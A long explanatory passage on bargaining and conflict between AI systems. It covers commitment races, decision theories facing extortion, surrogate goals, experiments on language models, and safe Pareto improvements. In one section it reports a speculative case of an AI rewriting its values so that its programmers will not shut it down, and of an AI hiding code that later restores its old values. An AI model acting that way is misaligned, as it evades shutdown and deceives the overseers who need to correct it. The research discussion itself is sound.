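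In a more military version, also raised in the debate, mostly aligned AIs persuade their governments in good faith to adopt hair-trigger commitments. A critic doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems that couldn't forecast the result. The reply was that leaders might see an AI outperform people in many other fields and wrongly assume it was good at this one too.

Others would leave the whole problem to aligned AI assistants, which could do the research much faster than people can. An AI that is bad at cooperating might design a better successor, since it would benefit from having one. Clifton worries that before that work is done, early teams of people and AIs could lock in a catastrophic commitment, or start from assumptions that distort all their later thinking about bargaining. He suggests writing a manual that tells overseers which kinds of reasoning about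 commitments to encourage or discourage. This is a limited answer, and many theoretical questions can still be left to the assistants.

### Values as bargaining tools

An AI normally has a reason to keep its values. If a paperclip maximiser started to care about thumbtacks instead, it would make fewer paperclips. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI can have a reason to change its values when other agents can see what it wants and treat it accordingly. If programmers were about to switch the paperclip maximiser off, it could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe. If it visibly rewrote itself to care about their wishes as much as about paperclips, they might let it run, and it would then make more paperclips than if they had switched it off.

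The same trick works in bargaining. Suppose two AIs must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An AI that has changed its values so that it would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, because the other prefers $20 to nothing. If both do this, both get nothing. Two incompatible commitments would have the same result, except that here each AI's demand is part of what it wants.

A developer can use values in this way too. An AI that hates giving in to blackmail discourages blackmailers who know about it. But the AI would have to tell blackmail from ordinary bargaining, which Miller and colleagues also consider difficult. (Decoy goals for threats also change what an AI defends, though not what its principal wants.)

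Competition could push this much further. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs with the same technology, each of which will die if it falls slightly behind. Each AI gains by repeatedly giving a little more weight to whatever makes others treat it well, until almost nothing is left of its original values. The survivors end up with nearly identical values, but they don't get the harmony that shared impartial values would bring, because each still competes for the resources it needs to survive. The AIs could avoid this outcome by agreeing to limit how far they change themselves, if they could stop one another from cheating.

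This is speculation, and it requires AIs that can rewrite their values and prove that they have done so. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could hide a program that later restores its old values. Others may therefore not trust the change, which would give the AI less to gain from making it. But if Miller and colleagues are right, the values a developer picks may not be the ones its AI ends up with.

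### The claim that survives

The original claim holds only if the AI shares the world with other agents that want something different and are strong enough to hurt or obstruct it, and if it cares about something those agents can affect. Under those conditions, no choice of values can by itself guarantee that an AI willing to defend its principal's interests will stay out of harmful conflict. A developer can still make conflict much less likely by keeping spite out of its AI and giving it concern for others, but to guarantee that the AI avoids such conflict, the developer would have to change something other than its own AI's values.

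## Can an AI protect itself by the way it makes decisions?

The extortionist that threatens to jam the hospital's computers gains only if the hospital's AI pays. A developer can change how that AI chooses between actions without changing its values. Philosophers call a general rule for choosing between actions a *decision theory*. Four such theories differ on how to respond to a threat that someone makes only because they predict the target will give in.

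### One threat and four answers

Suppose the extortionist has obtained a copy of the hospital's AI and tests it this morning. If the copy pays, the extortionist commits to attacking unless it is paid, and emails a demand for $100,000. If the copy refuses, the extortionist looks for another victim. The attack would do $500,000 of harm, as before. Tonight, before opening its email, the hospital's AI has to tell the payments system whether to pay or refuse any demand.

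An AI that uses *causal decision theory* (CDT) compares the effects of each action. Nothing the AI does tonight can remove an email that arrived this morning. If there is a demand, paying it saves $400,000, and if there isn't, the instruction makes no difference. So the AI chooses to pay. Its copy reasoned the same way this morning, so a demand is waiting and the hospital loses $100,000.

An AI that follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy chose. If it chooses to pay, its copy probably did too, so it should expect to find a demand, whereas it should expect none if it refuses. It therefore refuses, and the hospital loses nothing.

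Philosophers have argued about this difference since Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In the version in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), an agent gets one box whatever it does and can also take a second box, which holds a small sum. A highly accurate predictor has put a large sum in the first box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the second. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in them. EDT recommends taking only the first, or "one-boxing", because agents who do so usually find the large sum.

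EDT gives a different answer once the hospital's AI has read the demand. The AI now knows the demand exists, so refusing can't be evidence that it doesn't. The AI would lose $100,000 by paying and $500,000 by refusing, so it pays. An extortionist can therefore exploit an AI that follows EDT by making sure it reads the demand before it decides.

An AI that follows *functional decision theory* (FDT), which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, refuses even then. It treats its choice as the output of a procedure that its copy also runs, and chooses the output that would have the best results. If that output is to refuse a demand, the copy refuses too, and the extortionist never sends the demand.

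*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) also refuses. It chooses a policy for every situation using only what the agent believed at the outset, and keeps to that policy whatever the agent learns later. Imagine a stranger who tosses a fair coin. On heads he asks you for $100. On tails he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, so an updateless agent pays on heads, although by then it has nothing to gain. The hospital's AI refuses for a similar reason, since a policy of refusing looked better before any demand arrived. (It isn't clear how much FDT and UDT really differ. One commenter on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* knew of no case in which FDT clearly parts from an updateless version of EDT.)

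As DiGiovanni points out, an AI that follows CDT can also get this protection by binding itself in advance to resist exploitation. If the hospital's AI did so before the extortionist copied it, its commitment would cause the extortionist to go elsewhere. FDT and UDT are useful when the AI didn't foresee the threat.

### What a policy of refusing depends on

The extortionist needs at least a 9% chance of payment to make its threat worthwhile. If an AI is certain to refuse, the extortionist has no reason to threaten it, so the AI may never suffer any harm from its policy of refusing. But this works only if the extortionist can tell what the AI will do.

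Let *r* be the probability that the extortionist's prediction is right. A policy of paying costs the hospital $100,000 × *r* on average, because the extortionist sends a demand whenever it correctly predicts payment. A policy of refusing costs $500,000 × (1 − *r*), because the extortionist attacks whenever it wrongly predicts payment. Refusing costs less only if *r* is above 5/6, or about 83%. DiGiovanni doubts that people often face real versions of Newcomb's problem, since most supposed examples turn out to involve ordinary cause and effect. A job candidate who resolves to be bold, for instance, causes the interviewer to see a confident person. But an AI is easier to predict if others can run copies of it.

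Refusing to pay also protects the hospital only if the extortionist's behavior depends on its prediction. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider a "crazy" opponent that acts aggressively whatever it predicts. If a fraction *c* of extortionists threaten everyone and always carry out their threats, refusing costs the hospital 500*c* on average, even when the others predict perfectly. Paying costs 100, because then every extortionist sends a demand. So the hospital should refuse only if *c* is below 20%. Such an extortionist need not be irrational, since its maker may have built it to ignore predictions in the hope that most targets would notice and pay.

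Finally, the two sides have to agree on what counts as a threat, which requires a shared baseline of normal behaviour. Two drivers in a game of Chicken may both have a policy of never giving in to threats. If each regards driving straight as normal for itself and the other's refusal to swerve as a threat, neither swerves and they crash.

### Turning down unfair offers

Yudkowsky proposed a softer policy for demands that are merely greedy. Suppose two AIs have ten units to divide, and both get nothing if they disagree. One makes a demand, and the other, which thinks five each is fair, accepts or rejects it. If the first demands six, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The first AI can then expect slightly less than

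6 × 5/6 = 5,

which is what it would have got by asking for five. In general, the responder accepts a demand for *d* units, where *d* is above five, with a probability just under 5/*d*. A demand for eight succeeds less than 62.5% of the time, so it doesn't pay either.

To enforce this, the responder settles for 3.3 units on average against a demand for six, when it could get four by always accepting. But an AI that always accepted would soon face demands for nearly everything. One that always rejected unfair demands would deter them just as well, yet it would get nothing from a partner that asked for six because it sincerely thought six was fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the responder would still reach a deal with that partner about five times in six, and both would get nothing the rest of the time.

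They fail more often when failure does less damage. If the 100 racks are at stake, a fight leaves each side with 30 on average. An AI that thinks 50 each is fair and faces a demand for 60 must accept with a probability *p* low enough that the demander's average, 60*p* + 30(1 − *p*), is below 50. It must therefore accept less than two thirds of the time, so the two AIs fight more than a third of the time over a difference of ten racks.

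To reduce waste, Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI whose fair offer fails could make a series of further offers, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. It might start with 100 points each, then offer to take 98 and leave the other 99, then 96 and 98. If both sides do this, they usually reach an agreement without a fight, and neither gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness. DiGiovanni objects that a rival may not take part, because it may expect the other AI to back down anyway and fear that a safer procedure would encourage that AI to demand more. The other AI could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the rival had stayed out.

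### A fair split that resists threats

Yudkowsky's rule needs a fair split to start from. A researcher who writes as Diffractor devised one, the *ROSE value* (short for "random-order surplus extraction"), which is meant to give people less reason to threaten each other. It is simplest to apply when the two sides can pay each other.

An older solution, the *CoCo value*, shows why threats are a problem. It gives each side half of the most they could earn together, then adjusts for how far ahead one side would finish if each tried only to beat the other. Half of that lead is added to the stronger side's share and subtracted from the other's. The extortionist and the hospital do best together if there is no attack, for a joint total of $0. An attack would cost the hospital $500,000 and the extortionist $10,000, a lead of $490,000 for the extortionist. The CoCo value therefore awards the extortionist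 $245,000 for being able to attack. If the attack did ten times as much harm, the award would be about $2.5 million.

The ROSE value replaces the all-out struggle with a milder calculation. Let *E* be the most a side could get if it moved first and then paid the other just enough to do what was best for the two of them together. The other side's fallback is whatever it could get by simply looking after itself. If *T* is the most they could earn together, A's share is

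(*T* + *E*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>B</sub>) / 2.

Here *T* and the hospital's *E* are both 0. If the extortionist attacks first, the total falls by $510,000 and the hospital's fallback falls by $500,000, so the extortionist ends up $10,000 worse off than if it had done nothing. Its own *E* is therefore 0, and it gets nothing, no matter how harmful its weapon is.

But an extortionist can make its threat conditional. Suppose it sets up a device that attacks unless the hospital hands over $100,000. The hospital's best response on its own is to pay, so its fallback is now a loss of $100,000. The total is still 0, because the payment only moves money. The extortionist's *E* is then $100,000, and the ROSE value awards it half of that, or $50,000. This is still better than the CoCo value, because making the attack ten times as harmful wouldn't raise the award for the same demand. Diffractor acknowledged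 the weakness and later reported another solution that provably avoids it, though much of that work remained unfinished. Some games also have several ROSE solutions, so the two sides could disagree about which one to use.

### When the other side has the same idea

All these policies work best against an opponent that adapts to them. Martín Soto argues in the 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that two updateless AIs can still end up fighting. Each has to decide in advance which later information may influence its actions. Reacting to a rival's demand, like promising to back down, prevents a clash but invites exploitation. The best choice depends on the AI's *prior*, what it believed at the outset about the opponents it might meet. AIs with different priors may therefore settle on incompatible policies. The commitment race remains, but it now concerns which prior an AI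 starts from and how early it fixes its policy.

Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it reacts to any news as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the hard part is deciding how later actions should depend on the news. An AI makes that decision before it knows what kind of opponent it faces.

One commenter suggested a compromise where an AI acts on anything it works out by thinking but doesn't let observations change its policy. It would then never gain by thinking less. Soto doubted that every AI would accept this limit, because an AI that refused it might benefit from others accepting it.

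Greater intelligence may not help much either. Soto compares bargaining with the board game Go. An AI that gets better at Go will find it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Smarter AIs will be better at cooperating, but also better at taking a little more for themselves, and it isn't obvious which ability will grow faster.

DiGiovanni makes a similar objection to the advice to demand a fair share and reject unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness. Suppose one responder in ten accepts anything and the rest follow Yudkowsky's rule. A demand for eight units out of ten then brings in about

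0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.3,

which is more than a fair demand would. To deter it, the other responders would have to accept less than 58% of the time instead of 62.5%. But they can work this out only if they know how many responders give in, and AIs with different histories may make different guesses. An AI can therefore have good reason, given what it believes, to make a demand that its next opponent has good reason to reject.

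A shared decision theory wouldn't guarantee compatible demands. Two AIs could both follow FDT and still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts. Neither could then assume that its own choice to be fair determines what the other will do. Still, DiGiovanni doesn't expect very aggressive demands to be normal, because more opponents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

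### Room for second thoughts

An AI that fixes its policy early may not have thought of the possibility that later matters most. Macé and colleagues propose *open-minded updatelessness*, in which an AI that thinks of a new possibility works out the probability it should have given that possibility at the outset. It then follows the policy that would have been best at the outset, given that probability, as far as its past actions allow, whereas a closed-minded AI would keep to its original policy.

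Suppose the hospital's AI has only considered extortionists that leave refusers alone, so its policy is to refuse. Then a demand arrives, and the AI realises that some extortionists may threaten everyone. If it decides that it should have given this a 10% chance, refusing still costs less on average ($50,000) than paying ($100,000), so it refuses. If it decides on 50%, refusing costs $250,000 on average, so it changes its policy and pays.

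An extortionist that predicts this can exploit it. It would otherwise have left the hospital alone, but it knows that a demand will make the AI think of crazy extortionists and pay. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no policy that is best by the AI's revised beliefs can rule out this kind of exploitation. They would accept the exploitation. If there is a 50% chance that the extortionist is crazy, the open-minded AI always loses $100,000, while a closed-minded one loses $250,000 on average.

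Open-mindedness helps most when an AI made a bad commitment out of ignorance. An AI that bound itself to the Nash rule for dividing a prize before it had heard of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule could reconsider. But DiGiovanni points out that two updateless AIs may know about every rule and still avoid reacting to each other's demands to keep their bargaining power, which puts them back in a game of Chicken. An open-minded AI might even choose to become closed-minded, because rivals may find a fixed policy easier to predict and therefore more convincing.

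### What language models do

Leading language models tend to reject CDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, asked them about Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion. ("Thirder" refers to a separate puzzle about probability.) In the Smoking Lesion, smoking is harmless, but a hidden condition causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. CDT and FDT recommend smoking if you enjoy it, while a simple version of EDT advises against it because smoking would be evidence of the condition. The models one-boxed and smoked, as FDT recommends, but they may have learned these popular answers from their training data.

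Oesterheld and co-authors tested models more systematically in 2025 with a dataset of problems like Newcomb's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that the more capable models in that study had attitudes more favourable to EDT, and that Anthropic saw the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. Emery Cooper looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. On 13 of them, EDT and FDT recommend the same answer, so a preference for FDT can't explain most of the disagreement.

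Kundu and colleagues also had nine models play a single Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar their opponent was to them, from 0% to 100%. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With it, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and hardly ever the total welfare of both players. They seem to have cooperated because of their decision theory rather than concern for the other player.

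Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even against an opponent that was 100% similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80% but never at 100%, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise, so an opponent might be able to exploit such models by pretending to resemble them. The experiment measured cooperation, not resistance to threats, and each result is based on only ten answers.

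Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that after reinforcement learning in Prisoner's Dilemmas against a twin, Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which didn't have this training, each chose FDT in all 100 answers.

### Would smarter AIs correct a bad decision theory?

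An AI with mistaken beliefs about physics will make wrong predictions and can learn from them. The Center on Long-Term Risk holds that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves in this way. One reason to agree, given by DiGiovanni, is that no neutral test can show which theory is right. Each theory does best by its own standard. In Newcomb's problem, for example, those who take only one box usually leave richer, but a defender of causal decision theory replies that the predictor had already decided who would be rich, and that everyone would have got a little more by taking both boxes.

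Even an AI that could rewrite itself might fix only part of the problem. If the hospital's AI followed CDT, it would rewrite itself to refuse any extortionist who copies it tomorrow, because the change would cause that extortionist to stay away. But it would still plan to pay one who copied it yesterday, and CDT would give it no reason to change that plan, because nothing it does now can affect yesterday's prediction.

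The growing preference for EDT and FDT among language models could be a sign that better reasoning leads to agreement. But it could also come from their training data, and the experiment with Kimi suggests that developers can push a model the other way, perhaps without meaning to. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants to find out how much the attitudes of early AIs and their developers will shape how later AIs bargain.

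## What is a surrogate goal, and can an AI be given one?

A policy of refusing threats won't stop every extortionist from jamming the hospital network's computers. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives its AI to make failed threats harmless. The AI defends this goal as firmly as the things the principal cares about, so extortionists can threaten it instead, but the principal loses nothing if they thwart it.

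Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to Alice's threat to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business. Suppose Bob makes his AI dislike Alice burning her own money, so that it takes a threat to burn $100 exactly as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on the advertisements. Alice is then just as likely to get her way by threatening to burn the money. If the AI refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100, as she would have by paying for the advertisements, but Bob's business is unharmed.

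### What the hospital would gain

The hospital network could protect its patients in the same way. As before, the extortionist demands $100,000, and jamming the network's computers would cost the extortionist $10,000 and do $500,000 of harm. Suppose the network's AI pays 70% of the time and the extortionist always carries out the threat when the AI doesn't pay. The averages, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

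| | Threat to jam the computers | Threat to burn $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital's payments** | 70 | 70 |
| **Harm from executed threats** | 150 | 0 |
| **Extortionist's gain** | 67 | 67 |

The expected harm from failed threats falls from 0.3 × $500,000 = $150,000 to nothing. The extortionist expects to gain 0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $10,000 = $67,000 with either threat, so it loses nothing by switching to the harmless one. The hospital's average loss drops from $220,000 to $70,000, but it still pays as often as before, and the extortionist can still use the money to become more dangerous. A surrogate goal makes only failed threats harmless, so the hospital would still want other defences against extortion.

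### Where the idea came from

Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann coined the term in the first published account, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). Baumann imagines a woman who fears death threats and makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Her utility function changes from *U* to *U* + *V*, where *V* is a large penalty if the sphere exists. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can threaten to make the sphere instead. People can hardly rewrite their own values like this, though Baumann suggests that fury at flag burning might work a little like a surrogate goal for preventing harm to the country.

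Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), which is about outcomes worse than an AI quickly killing everyone. An AI with an exact description of human values can also work out what humans would find worst. A single flipped sign in its code could make it pursue that outcome, and an extortionist could threaten to bring it about. Yudkowsky argues that designers should keep an AI's design as far as possible from any design that would bring about such outcomes.

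One way to give an AI a surrogate goal would be to add a decoy: the AI would treat anyone writing a particular meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper as the worst possible event. Extortionists would then threaten to write the string. If the sign of the AI's utility function flipped, it would fill the universe with pieces of paper, which is bad but not worse than death.

Yudkowsky thinks this would fail, because the AI would realise that nobody would write the string unless the AI minded. It could then remove the danger by building a successor that doesn't care about the string. He suggests choosing an event that would sometimes happen anyway, so that the AI has a reason to keep caring about it, and making the penalty small enough that preventing the event doesn't dominate the AI's behaviour. But he would rather leave fates worse than death out of an early AI's goals.

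Baumann thinks the problem can be solved. The AI could also care about keeping its new values, though a rule against changing them might block unforeseen improvements. An updateless AI wouldn't need new values, because it would take threats against the sphere seriously if that were the best policy for protecting what it already cares about.

### Making the harmless threat worth choosing

An extortionist that can choose between two threats will make the one that pays better. It must therefore believe that the AI will respond to the surrogate threat, which is hard to arrange. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that the hospital's AI is only pretending and would ignore the burning of money. A threat to burn $10,000 is then worth

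0.95 × 67 − 0.05 × 10 = 63.15

to it, in thousands of dollars. That is less than 67, so it threatens the computers.

The surrogate threat must also take the extortionist no more money or effort than the original one, and the AI must be just as willing to concede to it. If the AI gave in less often to threats to burn money, extortionists would go back to attacking computers. If it gave in much more often, it would attract extortionists who would otherwise have left it alone. Baumann also warns against surrogate goals that make threats less profitable, because threateners might punish an agent for adopting one. They would target its original goals, since the agent cares only about those when it decides whether to adopt the surrogate.

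The Center on Long-Term Risk combines these conditions in the idea of *concession equivalence*. An AI is concession-equivalent if, for any demand, it is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goals that would be very slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. Without that slight difference, the extortionist would have no reason to choose the surrogate threat over threatening to jam the computers.

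A larger difference can make up for doubt. With a cost ratio of 1.5, the hospital's AI would respond to the burning of $10,000 as it would to an attack costing $15,000. Suppose it would pay 75% of the time to avoid the bigger attack. The extortionist with the 5% doubt then expects

0.95 × (0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 10) − 0.05 × 10 = 68.4

from threatening to burn money, and it switches. The hospital pays an extra $5,000 on average and avoids $150,000 of harm. This is no longer quite free for the hospital, and it makes extortion slightly more attractive, but it is a good bargain if it doesn't draw in many new extortionists.

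Concession equivalence concerns only what an AI does, so the AI doesn't have to dislike the burning of money. But without that dislike, something else has to make it follow its policy, because once an extortionist has threatened to burn $10,000, paying costs the hospital $100,000 and refusing costs it nothing.

### What each side can't see

Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that each side may know something the other doesn't. The hospital may believe that an attack costs $10,000 when the extortionist already has the software and could attack for $1,000. Threatening the computers is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1 = 69.7 to the extortionist, more than the 67 it expects from threatening to burn $10,000. It could threaten to burn only $1,000, but the hospital's AI would treat that as a feeble attack. A higher cost ratio would help here too, but the hospital would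 have to set it without knowing how high it needs to be.

A surrogate goal should also not distract the AI from its work. Baumann chose the platinum sphere because such spheres almost never occur unless someone makes one on purpose. Alternatively, the AI could care about the surrogate only when someone makes a threat. It would then have to recognise threats reliably, which is difficult because two parties can disagree about whether a demand is a threat or a trade.

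This makes it harder to convince anyone. Outsiders usually judge an agent's goals by its actions. The hospital's AI spends money every day on keeping its computers running and does nothing to protect banknotes, so an extortionist will conclude that it cares about the computers. The AI could spend something on protecting banknotes for show, but that would waste the hospital's money. Baumann hopes that developers can make an AI's goals visible to everyone, or let others run faithful simulations of it. They could also build in the surrogate goal from the start. An AI that acquires one later has a reason to keep it secret, since nobody can exploit a goal they don't know about.

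### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues ran what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios and corrected most of them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. Each scenario has three versions. In this one, ScamCo threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, to burn the same sum, or to waste it on something pointless. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each version and counted how often the model gave in.

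A model with a good surrogate goal should give in to threats to burn money as often as it used to give in to ordinary threats, and otherwise behave as before. But in early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, so they already treated the two alike. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones, so the results don't show how models respond to threats by default.

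The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to treat the burning of money like an equally expensive attack.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training on examples teaches the model the desired responses.
- **Three steps.** The model first checks whether someone is threatening to burn their own money. If so, it rewrites the text so that the person makes an ordinary threat at the same cost. It then answers the rewritten text in the usual way.
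- **Three steps with a trained translator.** A fine-tuned model does the rewriting.

With only twenty answers per version, the measured rates of two identical models that each gave in 50% of the time would differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the error expected from chance.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
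|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | Much worse than the others | Just over 5%, or over 10% without written reasoning |
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | About 9% |
| **Three steps** | Close second | 1–5%, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. The worry was that a model with the surrogate goal would try to stop money being burned even when there was no threat, for example by campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The percentages are rough conversions from squared errors.

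Fine-tuning and the three-step method had no measurable effect on responses to ordinary threats and little or no effect on scores on tests of general ability. Simple prompting did more damage. With it, Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, scored much worse on some of those tests, apparently because it refused to answer more often. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method overall because it has the fewest side effects.

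The comparison between fine-tuning and the three-step method is rough because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused so many requests to rewrite threats that the three-step method produced answers for just 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning worked better when GPT-3.5 was trained on its own answers to ordinary threats than on GPT-4's. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may well follow a simple prompt better.

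Developers can get a language model to behave as if it had a surrogate goal, at least when it has to choose between giving in and refusing. The experiments tested whether models treat the two threats alike. They didn't include a threatener who could choose which threat to make, so they don't show whether one would believe this and switch to the harmless threat.

### Would the hospital stay as cautious as before?

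The researcher Vojta Kovarik objects that surrogate goals assume an unrealistic situation, in which everyone otherwise behaves as if surrogate goals didn't exist. In Kovarik's example, a merchant sends caravans through a forest full of bandits. The merchant promises that the caravans will respond to harmless weapons as they would to real ones, so the bandits may as well carry harmless ones. With real weapons, giving in is worth 3 to the merchant and resisting is worth −2, because a fight destroys the goods and injures people. With harmless weapons, giving in is worth 4 and resisting is worth 9.

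Once more than half of the bandits carry harmless weapons, the merchant does better by telling every caravan to resist. This technically keeps the promise, since the caravans respond to both kinds of weapon the same way. But bandits who expect this will keep their real weapons. If each side believes it has moved first, the caravans resist real weapons and people die.

Nobody has to plan this. If merchants whose caravans happen to resist more often earn more, others will copy them. A company could likewise come to prefer tougher AI negotiators without ever deciding to take advantage of its surrogate goal. (A related worry, that such safeguards encourage higher demands, also depends on who commits to what first.)

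One commenter replied that the merchant should make a stronger promise. The caravans would work out how they would respond if every bandit had real weapons, and respond that way whatever the bandits carry. Kovarik agreed that this would solve the problem but didn't see how anyone could make such a promise credible. A world without surrogate goals might be so different that nobody could say how the merchant would have behaved in it. Kovarik thought such a promise was more realistic for a very powerful AI.

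Oesterheld replied that he and others already knew about the assumption, and that it sometimes holds. If an AI changes its own values immediately, the new values guide all its later decisions, so no part of it would still gain by getting tougher. Two people in a dispute could also sign a contract to pay their lawyers as if the harmless threats were real. A client might beg his lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would lose money by doing so. The client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer from the start, and Kovarik suspects that people are better at this than they realise.

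The objection therefore matters most when principals keep adjusting or replacing their agents, as companies do with AI models, and less in a one-off dispute, where neither side has had time to adapt. Kovarik guessed, with about 75% confidence, that surrogate goals and related ideas would turn out to redescribe things people already do, such as shouting at each other instead of fighting. Even if that is right, AI systems may be able to do these things more reliably, since it may be easier for them to make credible commitments.

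### Threats that don't move

Some threateners may ignore the surrogate goal. An extortionist that has bet on the hospital's computers failing will prefer to jam them, since burning money wouldn't win the bet. Another may not believe that the AI cares about money being burned. In these cases the hospital is no worse off than before, apart from any resources it used on the surrogate goal, because its AI still cares about the computers and responds to threats against them in the same way.

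An extortionist could also threaten both the surrogate goal and the original goal to put more pressure on the AI. To discourage this, Baumann recommends a surrogate goal with no upper limit on how badly it can be violated. If a bigger sphere is always worse, an extortionist that wants to raise the stakes can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of also threatening the original goal. The surrogate goal must also be unrelated to the original one. A surrogate goal of preventing murder would not help a woman who fears for her life, because a single death threat would target both goals.

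It can also be unclear what the harmless version of a threat is. If Alice runs negative advertisements, Bob can respond with positive ones. Oesterheld and colleagues ask how his AI should respond if she burns money, since that leaves no damage to repair. A developer would need an answer to train or test the AI. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, rather than comparing the AI's responses one by one.

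Third parties might also lead the extortionist to prefer threatening the hospital's computers over threatening to burn its own money, even if the hospital's AI treated both threats alike. An attack on the computers would alarm the hospital's insurer and the health ministry, which might press the hospital to pay or contribute to the ransom, but neither would care if the extortionist burned its own money.

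Baumann's solution is for all agents to adopt surrogate goals that overlap in the same way as their original goals, so that a harmless threat puts pressure on the same agents as the real one. That requires a lot of coordination, and some agents might cheat, for example by choosing an unusual surrogate that few threats would target.

Baumann also considers a bolder version, in which carrying out the threat would do good. The hospital's AI could be made averse to donations to cancer research. To carry out the threat, an extortionist whose demand failed would then have to give $10,000 to cancer research. But the AI would have to be averse to such donations only when they were part of a threat, or it would try to prevent ordinary donations too. Baumann calls this variant particularly brittle.

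### A change of values or of structure?

A surrogate goal is a structural remedy despite its name, because the hospital still has no interest in the extortionist's banknotes. With the three-step method, even the model's values can stay the same, because the system translates the threat before the model decides how to respond.

The choice of method could matter if developers forbid their AIs to change their own values without human approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that this rule, though a sensible precaution against misalignment, could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal after a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change. It suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

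The hospital can adopt a surrogate goal without the extortionist's agreement, which is an advantage over remedies that both sides must accept. But the hospital can't guarantee that the extortionist will believe the surrogate goal is real or prefer to target it, so a surrogate goal isn't an exception to the claim that no choice of values can guarantee peace.

A surrogate goal for one AI also works only against harm that someone threatens because the target wants to avoid it. The hospital's AI and the flood agency's AI would fight over the data centre to get its racks, and burning money wouldn't get either of them any. A harmless substitute for that fight would work only if both AIs accepted its result.

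## How can both sides gain without agreeing on what is fair?

By taking 50 racks each, the hospital's AI and the flood agency's AI could save the 40 racks that a fight would ruin. But if each is considering locking in a demand for 60 and expects the other to give way, each will see an even split as a loss of ten racks and turn it down. Whether an ordinary compromise is an improvement depends on what would have happened without it, and the two sides may disagree about that. They also have a reason to hide what they expect, because an AI that admits it would have backed down will probably get a worse offer.

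A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) avoids the need to agree on what is fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) considers principals who each leave a game to a representative whose judgement they trust. Let Π(*G*) be the outcome the representatives reach in a game *G*. A new game *G*′ is an SPI on *G* if every principal is certain to do at least as well under Π(*G*′) as under Π(*G*). The principals don't need to know what Π(*G*) would have been, or to consider it fair.

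Both sides can gain without agreeing on what is fair if the new game replaces each outcome with one that is at least as good for everybody, and gives the representatives no reason to play differently.

### A quarrel without armies

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or refrain, and each can raise an army or not. An army is worth having whatever the other country does, so both will raise one. That leaves four outcomes, with these payoffs from Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 draft:

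| | B demands | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **A refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war. Their parliaments could instead tell the negotiators to raise no army, but to treat conflicting demands as if they were as bad as a war. The negotiators would then face the same payoffs as before and presumably make the same choices. But if both demanded the desert, each country would actually get 1 instead of −3. The other three outcomes would keep their values.

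A parliament that expects to win the desert and one that expects a war can both accept this arrangement. Each gives the new instructions only if the other does too, because an unarmed country would be easy for an armed one to invade.

### The two assumptions

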